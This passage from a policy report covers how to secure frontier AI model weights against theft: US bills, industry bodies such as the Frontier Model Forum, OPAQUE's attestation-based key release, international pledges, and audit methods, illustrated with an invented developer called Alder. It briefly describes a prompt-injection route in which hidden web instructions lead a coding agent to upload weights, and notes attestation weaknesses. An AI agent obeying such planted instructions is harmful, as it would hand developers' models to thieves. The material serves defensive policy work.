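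The Gottheimer bill, introduced on 10 November, would make a review like the one in the June order compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. The finished weights are already on the company's servers when a review starts, so the bill does little to prevent theft during training.

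Anthropic's draft would let the government halt a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge of a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Poor weight security would rarely meet this test, because officials would have to predict both a theft and what the thief would do next.

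Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the outline includes risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Evaluators working inside a company before training begins could check its defences while there is still time to improve them. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

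*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, comes closest to a graded security requirement. Within six months, federal agencies would publish hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners with full access to a company's facilities and models would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect the model from theft. The proposal compares these examiners to the federal examiners who oversee large banks and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories.

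The proposal doesn't use RAND's levels, but an agency could connect the two scales with a rule such as "A model that could substantially help a non-expert build a biological weapon requires SL4." The agencies would still need to agree on what SL4 requires. Six months is a tight schedule for that, given how long NIST is taking to write its AI overlays and how much RAND's experts disagreed.

### Pre-emption of state laws

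Many of the arguments about a federal bill concern pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Stan reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for governing frontier AI on 7 October. It rests on six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the framework's role for federal testing. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good,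 the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replied that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state law. He argues that experience with other digital technologies shows a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories want a federal minimum that states can exceed.

Differences between state laws on weight security are not yet a large burden for developers. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same clause on unreleased weights, so a developer can write one description for all three. The argument for a single federal rule would be stronger if states began to set minimum requirements. For example, if one state required RAND's SL3 controls and another named the attackers a developer must withstand, the same servers would have to meet both requirements.

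The requirements in a federal law matter more than whether it overrides state laws. Suppose Congress required the NSA to test models and overrode every state law on frontier AI. Large developers would lose their state duty to publish and follow their practices for securing weights, and no federal duty would replace it. A federal minimum of SL3 with the same pre-emption clause would be a large improvement on the current state laws.

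Congress could also let states demand stronger security but require them to accept federal assessments. A hypothetical clause might read: "A state may require stronger protection of unpublished model weights than this Act requires. It shall accept an assessment under this Act as evidence of any control that the assessment covers." A developer would then need only one inspection of its encryption or staff access, and a state with stronger requirements would need to inspect only what the federal inspection had left out.

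### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants a dedicated AI committee and lists outside evaluation of AI companies among his priorities. Ted Cruz, the Republican who currently chairs the Commerce Committee, opposes moving AI to a new committee but hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

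In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Even if they all voted together, they would need four more senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. A binding law that Trump opposed would therefore need substantial Republican support.

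Weight theft may be one of the easier subjects on which to find political agreement. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and says nobody in Congress likes this. His claim is a suspicion, not a documented theft, but politicians who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy can agree that a rival state shouldn't have the weights. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful models. Such a law would apply before the new weights existed, earlier than any pre-release review. It would also have to define what counts as fixed, and if the concern is a foreign state, SL4 is the natural standard.

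Congress can also add a requirement to a bill it has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence act, which is how section 1513 became law. To block the requirement, a president would have to veto the whole act. The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee draft for the fiscal 2027 act already includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. A short amendment to section 1513 could add the missing deadline and clarify which copies it covers: "The Secretary shall publish the framework within 180 days. Its requirements shall apply to every copy of the weights of a covered system that a contractor holds."

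## Agreeing shared security practices within industry

Frontier developers can agree on how to protect model weights without waiting for Congress. Through an industry body, they can warn one another about attackers, settle on common terms, publish a baseline of good practice and certify the companies that meet it. The Frontier Model Forum, funded by six of the largest AI companies, has published a baseline and set up a way to share warnings. Its baseline doesn't set a security level, and a company can join without showing how well it protects its weights.

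### What one company can't do alone

A developer sees only the attacks on its own systems. Suppose an intruder tries the same technique on six developers in turn, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing. If every developer that notices promptly warns the others, the sixth has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of being warned before the intruder arrives. If developers that notice warn the others only half the time, the chance falls to about 56 percent (1 − 0.85⁵). These figures are invented, and a careful attacker would change technique between targets, but even an incomplete warning system would help the later targets.

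Developers also need to agree on common terms. A developer can describe its security as SL3, but customers can't compare it with its rivals unless those rivals use the same scale. Certification needs someone other than the developer to check its security and refuse a certificate if necessary. RAND has described a model for an industry body that would do this.

### The Frontier Model Forum's baseline

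Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It still had only those six members in June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director's testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). The members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*).

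The Frontier Model Forum set out its baseline for protecting models from theft in *Foundational Security Practices*, an issue brief from July 2024. The Forum drew on what its members had already published and on discussions with their security experts. It recommends that developers encrypt stored weights, require two or more administrators to cooperate on "security-critical tasks", use phishing-resistant login, monitor staff accounts for unusual activity, and hire teams to stage attacks.

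Several of these practices match RAND's measures for SL2 and SL3. But the brief has the same gaps as the standards examined earlier. It mentions weights but doesn't specify an attacker, has no grades and makes independent audits optional. It also leaves each company to decide whether exporting the weights is a security-critical task. The Forum didn't adopt RAND's five levels, which had been published earlier that year, and said its own recommendations "may not apply to all firms in all situations".

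The Forum called the brief the first in a series that would go into more depth, but its later security work has mostly dealt with other subjects. The Forum's *AI Security Workstream* lists two further publications, one about using AI to defend computer systems and the other, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), about companies that train a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, so the controls in RAND's catalogue would do little to prevent it. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, and none has a title about security levels for weights.

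The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) contains an idea that drafters could use. The Forum warns about agents that can read private data, read untrusted material and send messages outside the company. If a developer's coding agent can do all three, and the private data includes model weights, an attacker could hide instructions on a web page that make the agent upload the weights. The Forum suggests that in risky uses no agent should have all three abilities. For weights, a testable version would be: "No agent that can read weights may both read outside material and send data outside the company." The Forum acknowledges that such limits make agents less useful.

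The Frontier Model Forum has also shown that its members can agree on a graded scale. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how broad those capabilities are, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and use. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. A scale for weight security would need the same test, but would probably be harder to agree on because it would rank the members themselves.

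A formal standard might eventually go further than the Forum's briefs. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a project at INCITS, an accredited US standards developer, to write a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI. Meserole has endorsed the project. If the finished standard includes graded levels of protection for weights, a law or contract could cite them. But the standard could also let each company choose its own level, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

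### Sharing warnings about attackers

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that it covers flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The part about threats matters most for weights, because it lets members exchange details of who is trying to gain unauthorised access, how they do it, and what technical traces they leave.

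Suppose one member of the Frontier Model Forum finds that an intruder got in through a maintenance contractor's account and sent files to a particular server. It can warn the other members, who can then search their own records for that server and check the contractor's accounts. They can't use the warning to win over the victim's customers. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all connected with safety or security.

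But the victim of a theft doesn't have to tell anyone, and the state laws don't require a report either when the theft injures nobody. A warning might reach the other five members but not state officials or smaller developers.

The Frontier Model Forum reports good results but gives few details. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May, the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies without describing them. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had earlier said it was unclear how members implement and use the agreement. Some secrecy makes sense, but an annual count of warnings about attempted weight theft would reveal little sensitive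 information and would show whether members use the agreement to share such warnings.

Some members have promised to be more open. According to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced in April that they planned to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Forum. They also plan to report publicly on attempts to steal their proprietary information.

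The Forum wants lawmakers to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that companies will share less if warning a competitor also triggers a duty to report to a regulator. That concern is reasonable for failed break-ins, but it is a weaker reason to exempt a completed theft of frontier weights from mandatory reporting, because the thief has the model even if nobody has used it to cause harm yet.

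### The Coalition for Secure AI and OPAQUE's standard

The Coalition for Secure AI, hosted by the standards organisation OASIS, started in July 2024 with a broader group of founders, including Nvidia and Intel as well as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Having chip makers involved could help with the hardware features that SL5 needs. At launch, the coalition planned work on the software supply chain, on preparing defenders for AI, and on managing AI security risks. The supply chain work is relevant to theft because a compromised software package can give an intruder a route to the weights. But the launch plan did not include graded security levels for weights or a scheme for certifying members.

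In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing for AI, released a technical standard that deals with weights directly. The Weight Custody Manifest is for a developer that sends its model to run on a customer's machines, where a contract alone can't stop the customer from copying it. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and signs a list of conditions that the customer's system must meet. When the customer starts the model, the system goes through these steps:

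1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker, a separate service, for a challenge that it can use only once.
2. The server's processor, and its graphics chip if the conditions require it, produce signed evidence about the software now running. The evidence includes the challenge, so nobody can reuse it later.
3. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them and the age of the evidence.
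4. If everything matches the conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open. If anything doesn't match, it sends no key.

The developer can also withdraw access later. That would stop the customer from unlocking the weights again, but wouldn't recover a copy the customer had already extracted.

OPAQUE's public demonstration proves much less than the design is meant to achieve. It runs the broker and the customer's program together in one ordinary piece of software, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the accompanying test suite test the code's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of graphics chips. OPAQUE says that it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but a customer would still have to test the hardware it plans to use. The suite divides its checks into four levels that are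 unrelated to RAND's, so a buyer shouldn't accept a pass at the third level as proof of SL3.

An attacker who has extracted a signing key from a chip can also produce evidence that the broker can't distinguish from valid evidence. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. This is a serious weakness because a dishonest customer may have the machine in its own building, with plenty of time to attack it. The standard also doesn't protect copies of the weights on the developer's own training cluster.

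Still, the manifest has an automatic penalty, which the Forum's outputs lack.

| Output | Who wrote it | What a company must do | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's security baseline | The Forum, with members' security experts | Nothing, since it contains only recommendations | Nobody | No penalty |
| The Forum's sharing agreement | The Forum, with members' experts and lawyers | Use shared information only for permitted purposes | The Forum names no outside checker | The Forum has announced no penalty |
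| The Forum's guidance on agents | The Forum, with security experts | Nothing, since it contains only suggestions | Nobody | No penalty |
| The Forum's jailbreak ratings | The Forum, with members' security experts | Nothing | Whoever rates the jailbreak | No penalty |
| Weight Custody Manifest | OPAQUE | Meet the conditions that the model's developer has signed | The key broker | The weights stay encrypted |

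Under a 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, applicants must publish guidelines for managing risk, show that they review the safety of their models, support outside research and fund the Forum for at least three years. A company with only SL1 security could meet these criteria.

California's law could give the baseline some legal force, however, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer states in its framework that it follows the Forum's foundational practices, leaving its weights unencrypted would arguably break state law. Practices that the brief describes only as options would be much harder to enforce this way.

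### What competition law allows

US antitrust law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. A safety purpose doesn't automatically exempt an agreement, so the legal risk depends on what the companies promise each other.

Telling a competitor the address of an attacker's server has little effect on competition. A joint promise to reach SL3 is legally riskier because it raises costs and could shut out smaller companies, especially if members also agree not to do business with anyone below that level. The members would have a better defence if the requirement addressed a documented threat and any developer could qualify on the same terms. A promise that nobody will train a more capable model until everyone reaches SL4 would be the hardest to defend, because it looks like an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce.

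The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement contains nothing close to that kind of promise. Members can use the information only for safety and security, and the Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. The Forum had a mandate to set up information sharing when it launched in July 2023, but its members took 20 months to sign even this limited agreement.

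Meserole told Congress that the companies need clearer guidance on which security information they can share under antitrust and export control law. Export rules could matter more if the Forum admits foreign developers, since sending technical details abroad may require a licence. A statute that set a minimum security level would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

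### Whether industry should lead

Companies know their own systems best, and the SL5 Standard relied on security engineers from frontier developers. Industry can also act sooner than government. The Frontier Model Forum published its baseline in 2024, while NIST still hasn't issued a draft overlay for AI developers. Companies may also follow rules more willingly when they helped to write them. The Forum includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, so a voluntary body can sometimes reach a company that rejects an official code.

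The Frontier Model Forum's record since 2024 makes the argument about speed less convincing. More than two years after its first brief, it hasn't published the promised detail on protecting weights. Limited funding may be part of the reason. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) puts its operating revenue for the 2025 fiscal year at $3 million, less than a third of the budget of the US government's small AI testing centre. The Forum's revenue has to cover biology, cyberattacks and safety frameworks as well as security, and is unlikely to be enough for serious inspections of six frontier developers.

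Agreement by consensus also favours the least ambitious member. If five companies would accept SL3 and one would accept only SL2, they can agree on SL2 or on wording vague enough to suit all six. This may be why the baseline from the Forum, which set out to document "consensus approaches", is vague. The vagueness could also reflect the fact that security practices for frontier AI were less developed in 2024.

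The Forum would find it harder to discipline members, because it depends on them for its board and its income. If all six paid equal fees, expelling one would cost it a sixth of that income. It could instead publish each member's security level, but the company with the weakest security would have a strong reason to object.

Finally, an industry standard binds only those who join. xAI signed the White House Accord but isn't a member of the Forum, and neither is Mistral or any Chinese developer. If their models are nearly as good, a thief can steal from one of them instead of from the six members. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, which would help them notice attackers but wouldn't oblige them to protect their weights better.

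## Aligning international commitments and national rules

Governments collected promises about weight security before any legislature required it. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the United States, Britain, the G7 and a summit in Seoul each produced a voluntary text that mentions model weights. None of them sets a level of protection, so a developer could follow all four at almost any point on RAND's scale of security levels. Similar wording later appeared in American state laws and the EU's code of practice. Large developers now have to describe the same safeguards to several authorities, and the work this takes depends on how consistent their rules are.

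### From a pledge to a statute

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told the Biden White House that they would invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The administration had consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies accepted the same wording that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records.

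JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* gives a fuller version. The companies would treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to people whose jobs require it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. An assessor could check the access rule by comparing accounts with job descriptions. The insider programme only has to match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with weak protection for those could comply with an equally weak programme for its weights.

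The UK government published the most practical of the four texts, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on 27 October, days before it hosted an international AI safety summit. The document describes nine groups of practices, one of which covers security controls and model weights. It recommends that companies track their models and other assets, screen contractors as well as permanent staff, and make the board responsible for security. It gives terrorism and hostile states as examples of threats to consider. But the government called the document a "potential menu" and didn't require any combination of the practices.

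Three days later, the G7 leaders agreed on a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, offers voluntary guidance for companies that build the most advanced systems. The sixth of the principles behind it calls for "robust security controls", which "may include securing model weights and algorithms, servers, and datasets". Because of the word "may", a company could protect its datasets, neglect its weights and still claim to have followed the principle.

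*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, calls the G7 package a promising signal of international alignment. But the governments' only agreement on weight security was that it matters.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. The UK and South Korea announced them with 16 companies, including Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the American phrase about "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and connects weight security to the danger a model poses. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain which safeguards, such as "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", would keep its models below them. If no safeguards could do that, it would not develop or deploy the model. This implies that a company shouldn't train a sufficiently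 dangerous model it can't protect, but each company sets its own threshold for danger.

| Text | Attacker | Level | Date | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Insiders, and otherwise unspecified | Insider programme to match the company's protection of its top trade secrets | Immediate start, but no deadline for any safeguard | None |
| UK "Emerging processes" | Hostile states and terrorists, as examples | "Proportionate" measures | None | None required |
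| G7 principles and code | Insiders, and otherwise unspecified | "Robust" controls | None | Voluntary reports to the OECD, from 2025 |
| Seoul commitments | Insiders, and otherwise unspecified | "Robust" controls, tied to the company's own risk thresholds | A published framework by the French summit of February 2025 | The company explains what role, if any, outsiders have |

California's SB 53 also uses "unreleased model weights", and New York and Illinois follow it. The EU code uses "unreleased" for the parameters it protects and has a separate group of safeguards against insiders. The state laws and the EU code also have close equivalents of the published safety framework in the Seoul commitments. Similar wording doesn't prove that the drafters copied the pledges, but the American laws have much the same gaps. They make the promise enforceable without specifying which attackers developers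 must defend against or what security level they must meet.

The 2023 fact sheet also helps with the dispute over whether weights are still "unreleased" once customers can use a chatbot. Its next sentence says that weights should "be released only when intended", which makes sense only if releasing weights means letting them leave the company's control. Elsewhere, the fact sheet uses "release" for the launch of an AI system, so the word already had two meanings. A Californian court wouldn't have to follow a White House fact sheet, but this earlier use of "released" for weights supports the wider reading, under which the duty continues after launch.

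### What the signatories published

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. All of the policies except Naver's cover weight security. Ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories are on the list. The other six, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were not on it ten months after the deadline they had accepted.

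The published policies filled one of the gaps in the pledges. METR observed that developers commit to stopping "increasingly sophisticated adversaries" as their models become more dangerous. Each developer still chooses which adversaries to defend against, and a policy describes a company's plans rather than the security it has installed. The Seoul text also lets a company withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company should still share those details with trusted bodies, such as its own government, but the public cannot tell whether it has.

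The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the reporting system for the G7 code. Companies fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers online. The OECD asks how a company ensures it keeps weights in an "appropriately secure environment" with limited access, how often it reviews its security, and whether it has an insider threat detection programme. A company could answer "yes" to the last question if its programme consisted of one part-time employee, and none of these questions covers which attackers the company could stop.

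CAIDP lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the first wave of reports in April 2025, along with seven Japanese companies and a preparatory school. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD (2025) concluded from them that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more secure. This is encouraging, but the conclusion is based on the companies' own accounts. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing on the OECD's website is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.

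The answers on security were also rather general. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that strong cybersecurity was the norm among participants and often followed ISO or NIST standards. The main standards from those bodies don't specify an attacker either, so readers can't tell from such an answer whether a participant meets SL2 or SL4.

The OECD revised the questionnaire in 2026 to suit smaller firms and companies that use AI but don't develop it. IT-Online reports that more than 50 companies have pledged to complete it. The larger group of respondents will make the results more representative of the industry, but I doubt that questions written for so many kinds of company will become more specific about frontier weights.

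### Chinese commitments

At least one Chinese developer, Zhipu, has made a comparable promise by signing the Seoul commitments, which include both passages on weights. However, METR's list of published policies contains no Chinese company. Zhipu's signature doesn't commit the Chinese government. China isn't in the G7, and it wasn't among the 20 governments that the White House named in 2023. It remains unclear whether any official Chinese text contains a similar clause on weights.

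The clause would also cover less in China than in the United States. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. A promise to protect unreleased weights would cover those models only until publication.

### Talks and proposals in 2026

The main international work of 2026 dealt with reporting and testing models. In February, the OECD and Japan's communications ministry co-hosted a session on the reporting framework during the AI summit in New Delhi (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*). In July, an international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice guidance, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain.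 Its guidance covers how to evaluate AI, not how to protect weights.

On 12 October, AISI offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to work with developers and others on technical practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The offer follows the British prime minister's commitment to work towards standards under which companies develop the most capable systems "securely and with appropriate transparency". AISI argues that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

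AISI says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Its proposal could still matter for weight security if the resulting practices specify an attacker to defend against and a test of the defence, because a standards body could adopt them and a legislature could then cite the standard. The UK government has already used a voluntary document to shape a standard. Officials wrote its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) to feed into the ETSI standard that followed. If AISI settles for words like "robust" and "proportionate", any standard based on its practices will have the same gaps as the 2023 texts.

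Britain has no law on frontier AI that could make such a standard binding. The parliamentary committee warned in November that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will get access to new models or be told about incidents. It listed ten areas where the UK's arrangements have gaps, including independent checks of companies' safety claims and controls on models during training. None of the ten headings mentions weight theft. The committee also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety and security.

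A British duty to report some incidents may come sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that ministers intend to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Covering near misses would go well beyond the injury test in the American state laws. But the AI minister described the amendments as protection against loss of control and AI-powered threats, and the theft of weights by a human burglar is neither. The drafters could make clear that such theft is covered by listing theft of unpublished weights as a serious incident.

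### Three ways to align the rules

Legislatures can copy one another's text, as California, New York and Illinois largely did. Copying saves developers work, but it also spreads mistakes, such as the injury test that New York copied from California. Courts can also interpret the same words differently. For example, one state's courts might decide that a model stops being "unreleased" at launch, while another's decide that it doesn't. Shared text works best for definitions, because nobody benefits when states define a term differently.

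Under mutual recognition, the legal texts can differ, but one authority accepts an audit that a company commissioned for another. This saves the company repeated inspections and limits the number of outsiders who learn how its defences work. The danger is that the second authority assumes the audit establishes more than it does. An Illinois audit, for example, checks only whether a company has kept its own promises, so an authority that accepted it as proof of adequate security would unknowingly lower its standard.

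Authorities in different jurisdictions would be safer recognising an auditor's findings than the overall verdict. A finding that a company encrypts all 400 stored copies of its model weights is equally useful in Brussels and Chicago, but whether the company complies depends on the law in question. The authorities would still have to agree on who may audit and how.

Politics can interrupt this kind of cooperation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the newest models, and that AISI has since resumed its tests. A British authority blocked in this way would have had a strong reason to accept an American auditor's report, since it couldn't send its own people, but it would also have been relying on a government that had just denied it access.

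A mapping table sets the requirements of different regimes side by side and marks where they match. It needs no change in the law, so a company, a standards body or a nonprofit can publish one. METR's comparison, an early example, prints passages from the EU code and SB 53 next to extracts from companies' own policies. The OECD has also aligned its revised questionnaire with several risk management systems.

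A mapping table can make different requirements look equivalent. Both the EU code and SB 53 cover the protection of unreleased weights, so a careless table would tick both. But the code requires companies to adopt listed safeguards or equivalents, while SB 53 requires them only to describe their safeguards and follow that description. A useful table would record whether each match is full, partial or in subject only, and would list the evidence each authority accepts.

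### One register under four regimes

Alder, the invented company that signed the EU code, keeps a register of every copy of its weights. Each entry gives the copy's location, device, creation date and the person responsible, and records whether the copy is encrypted. Every week, software scans the company's storage for unregistered copies. Alder needs the register because it can't encrypt or monitor a copy it has forgotten, though the register doesn't stop a thief by itself.

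Suppose it is 2028, when Illinois's framework and audit duties apply. Alder is large enough to be covered by both state laws and has signed the Seoul commitments.

| Regime | Does it require a register? | Evidence it accepts | What Alder can reuse | What conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, or an equivalent safeguard | A confidential description in the Model Report, plus any available outside reviews | The register's design document and the Illinois audit report | The AI Office needs more detail than Alder can safely publish |
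| California | Only if Alder's framework promises one | A public description that is true and that Alder follows | A shortened version of the EU description | A promise to list "every copy" makes a single omission a possible violation |
| Illinois | Only if Alder's framework promises one | The same public description, plus a yearly outside audit | The Californian text and the weekly scan results | Alder may forbid the auditor to take copies, which leaves little for a second authority to re-examine |
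| Seoul commitments | No | A public safety framework, with further detail for trusted bodies | The Californian text | Nothing, since the pledge adds no test of its own |

Alder can reuse most of the work. It needs one master document that describes the register, a public version without server names or locations, and a file of scan results. Alder could also use the public version to answer part of the OECD's question about secure storage. It shouldn't send the register itself to anyone, because a thief could use it to find the servers. An official or auditor can inspect the register at Alder's offices.

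The regimes conflict over how to treat errors in the register. Suppose it lists 400 copies but the auditor finds 403, because an engineer made three backups the day before. The AI Office would mainly consider whether the safeguard still works, and a register that is more than 99 percent complete, with a weekly scan to find missing copies, probably does. California and Illinois would consider whether Alder did what it published, and the three unregistered backups would break a published commitment to register every copy.

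Alder made the claim in good faith, so it probably wasn't a false statement under SB 53, but Alder still failed to follow its own framework. If a court counted each missing copy separately, the maximum penalty would be $3 million in California. In Illinois it could be $7 million, with $1 million for the first copy and $3 million for each of the other two. A court would be unlikely to impose anything like that for three backups that were a day old, but the risk might lead Alder's lawyers to cut the public promise to "We maintain an inventory of important assets" and keep the exact version for the AI Office, so the public would learn less because Alder had a good register.

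Alder can avoid most of the conflict by promising what its system does: "We register every stored copy of our unpublished weights. We scan for unregistered copies every week, and we register or delete each one within 24 hours of finding it." The three backups would then not break the promise, as long as Alder dealt with them in time. The new wording is also easier to audit, since the scan results show when Alder found each copy and when it acted. If Alder later switches to monthly scans, it has to publish the change in California within 30 days, and it should correct its EU description at the same time.

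All four regimes would still need to define "copy" the same way. The definition should cover only stored files, because the running model is held in memory on perhaps thousands of inference servers, and a register of those in-memory copies would change every minute. Compressed versions should count, since a thief could still use them. A shared definition might read: "A copy is any stored file from which someone could run the model or a version of similar capability, including backups, compressed files and fine-tuned versions." The servers that load the weights into memory would need a separate list.

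For this safeguard, only that definition is worth the trouble of making identical across the rules. A mapping table would show Alder which parts of its master document go to which authority, and somebody could publish one now. Mutual recognition would help most with the yearly audit, because the AI Office could accept the Illinois auditor's count of 403 copies and decide for itself whether the three omissions matter.

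## Verifying and enforcing a required security level

To decide whether a company meets a required security level, an assessor must check every safeguard that the rule lists and judge whether together they would stop the attacker it names. Counting the copies of a model's weights, for example, checks only one safeguard. Inspection can show fairly well whether the safeguards are in place, but nobody can fully establish whether they would stop a state, even with staged attacks, because a state has more time and fewer legal limits than any hired tester. In the older security regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, regulators also checked too little or couldn't make companies fix what they found.

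### An assessment from start to finish

Suppose Congress has made the earlier combined clause binding on Alder, the invented developer with about SL3 security. The clause sets a target of protecting against organised criminals and insiders, and requires three minimum controls. An assessor arrives to check whether Alder complies.

The assessor first has to establish which systems hold the weights. The assessor can start with Alder's register, but it lists only the copies Alder knows about, and the weekly scan searches only the storage that someone has connected to it. The assessor can compare both with the invoices from Alder's cloud providers. An account that Alder pays for but the scan never searches may contain forgotten copies. The assessor also needs to include systems that hold no weights but control access to them, such as the server that issues staff logins, since a thief who controls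 that server can pose as any employee.

Alder then hands over its policies, network diagrams, access lists and earlier test reports. The assessor can tell from these documents what Alder intends and whether the design could work, but not whether Alder does what they describe. A policy that managers approved the week before the visit is poor evidence of normal practice. Mitch and colleagues point out that the review is also partly subjective, because it depends on the assessor's view of how much security is enough.

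Settings are better evidence than policies because the assessor can test them directly, for example by trying to copy a file from a researcher's account. If a program can read the settings of all 1,000 staff accounts, the assessor doesn't need to rely on a sample of 25. But an inspection covers only a single day. Alder knew the date and could have closed its risky accounts the night before, so the assessor should also ask for six months of change records and make some visits unannounced.

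Interviews can reveal habits that don't show up in the settings. Mitch and colleagues suggest talking to security staff, developers and executives, walking through procedures with them, and comparing what they do with the plan the company submitted. A researcher might mention that her team shares an administrator's login because approvals take two days. She is less likely to admit this in front of her manager, and her information may be out of date, so the assessor should interview staff privately and then check the access records for the shared login.

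Hired attackers then try to reach the weights. If they succeed, they have proven that Alder's security has a weakness, regardless of what is written in its documents. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, as explained below.

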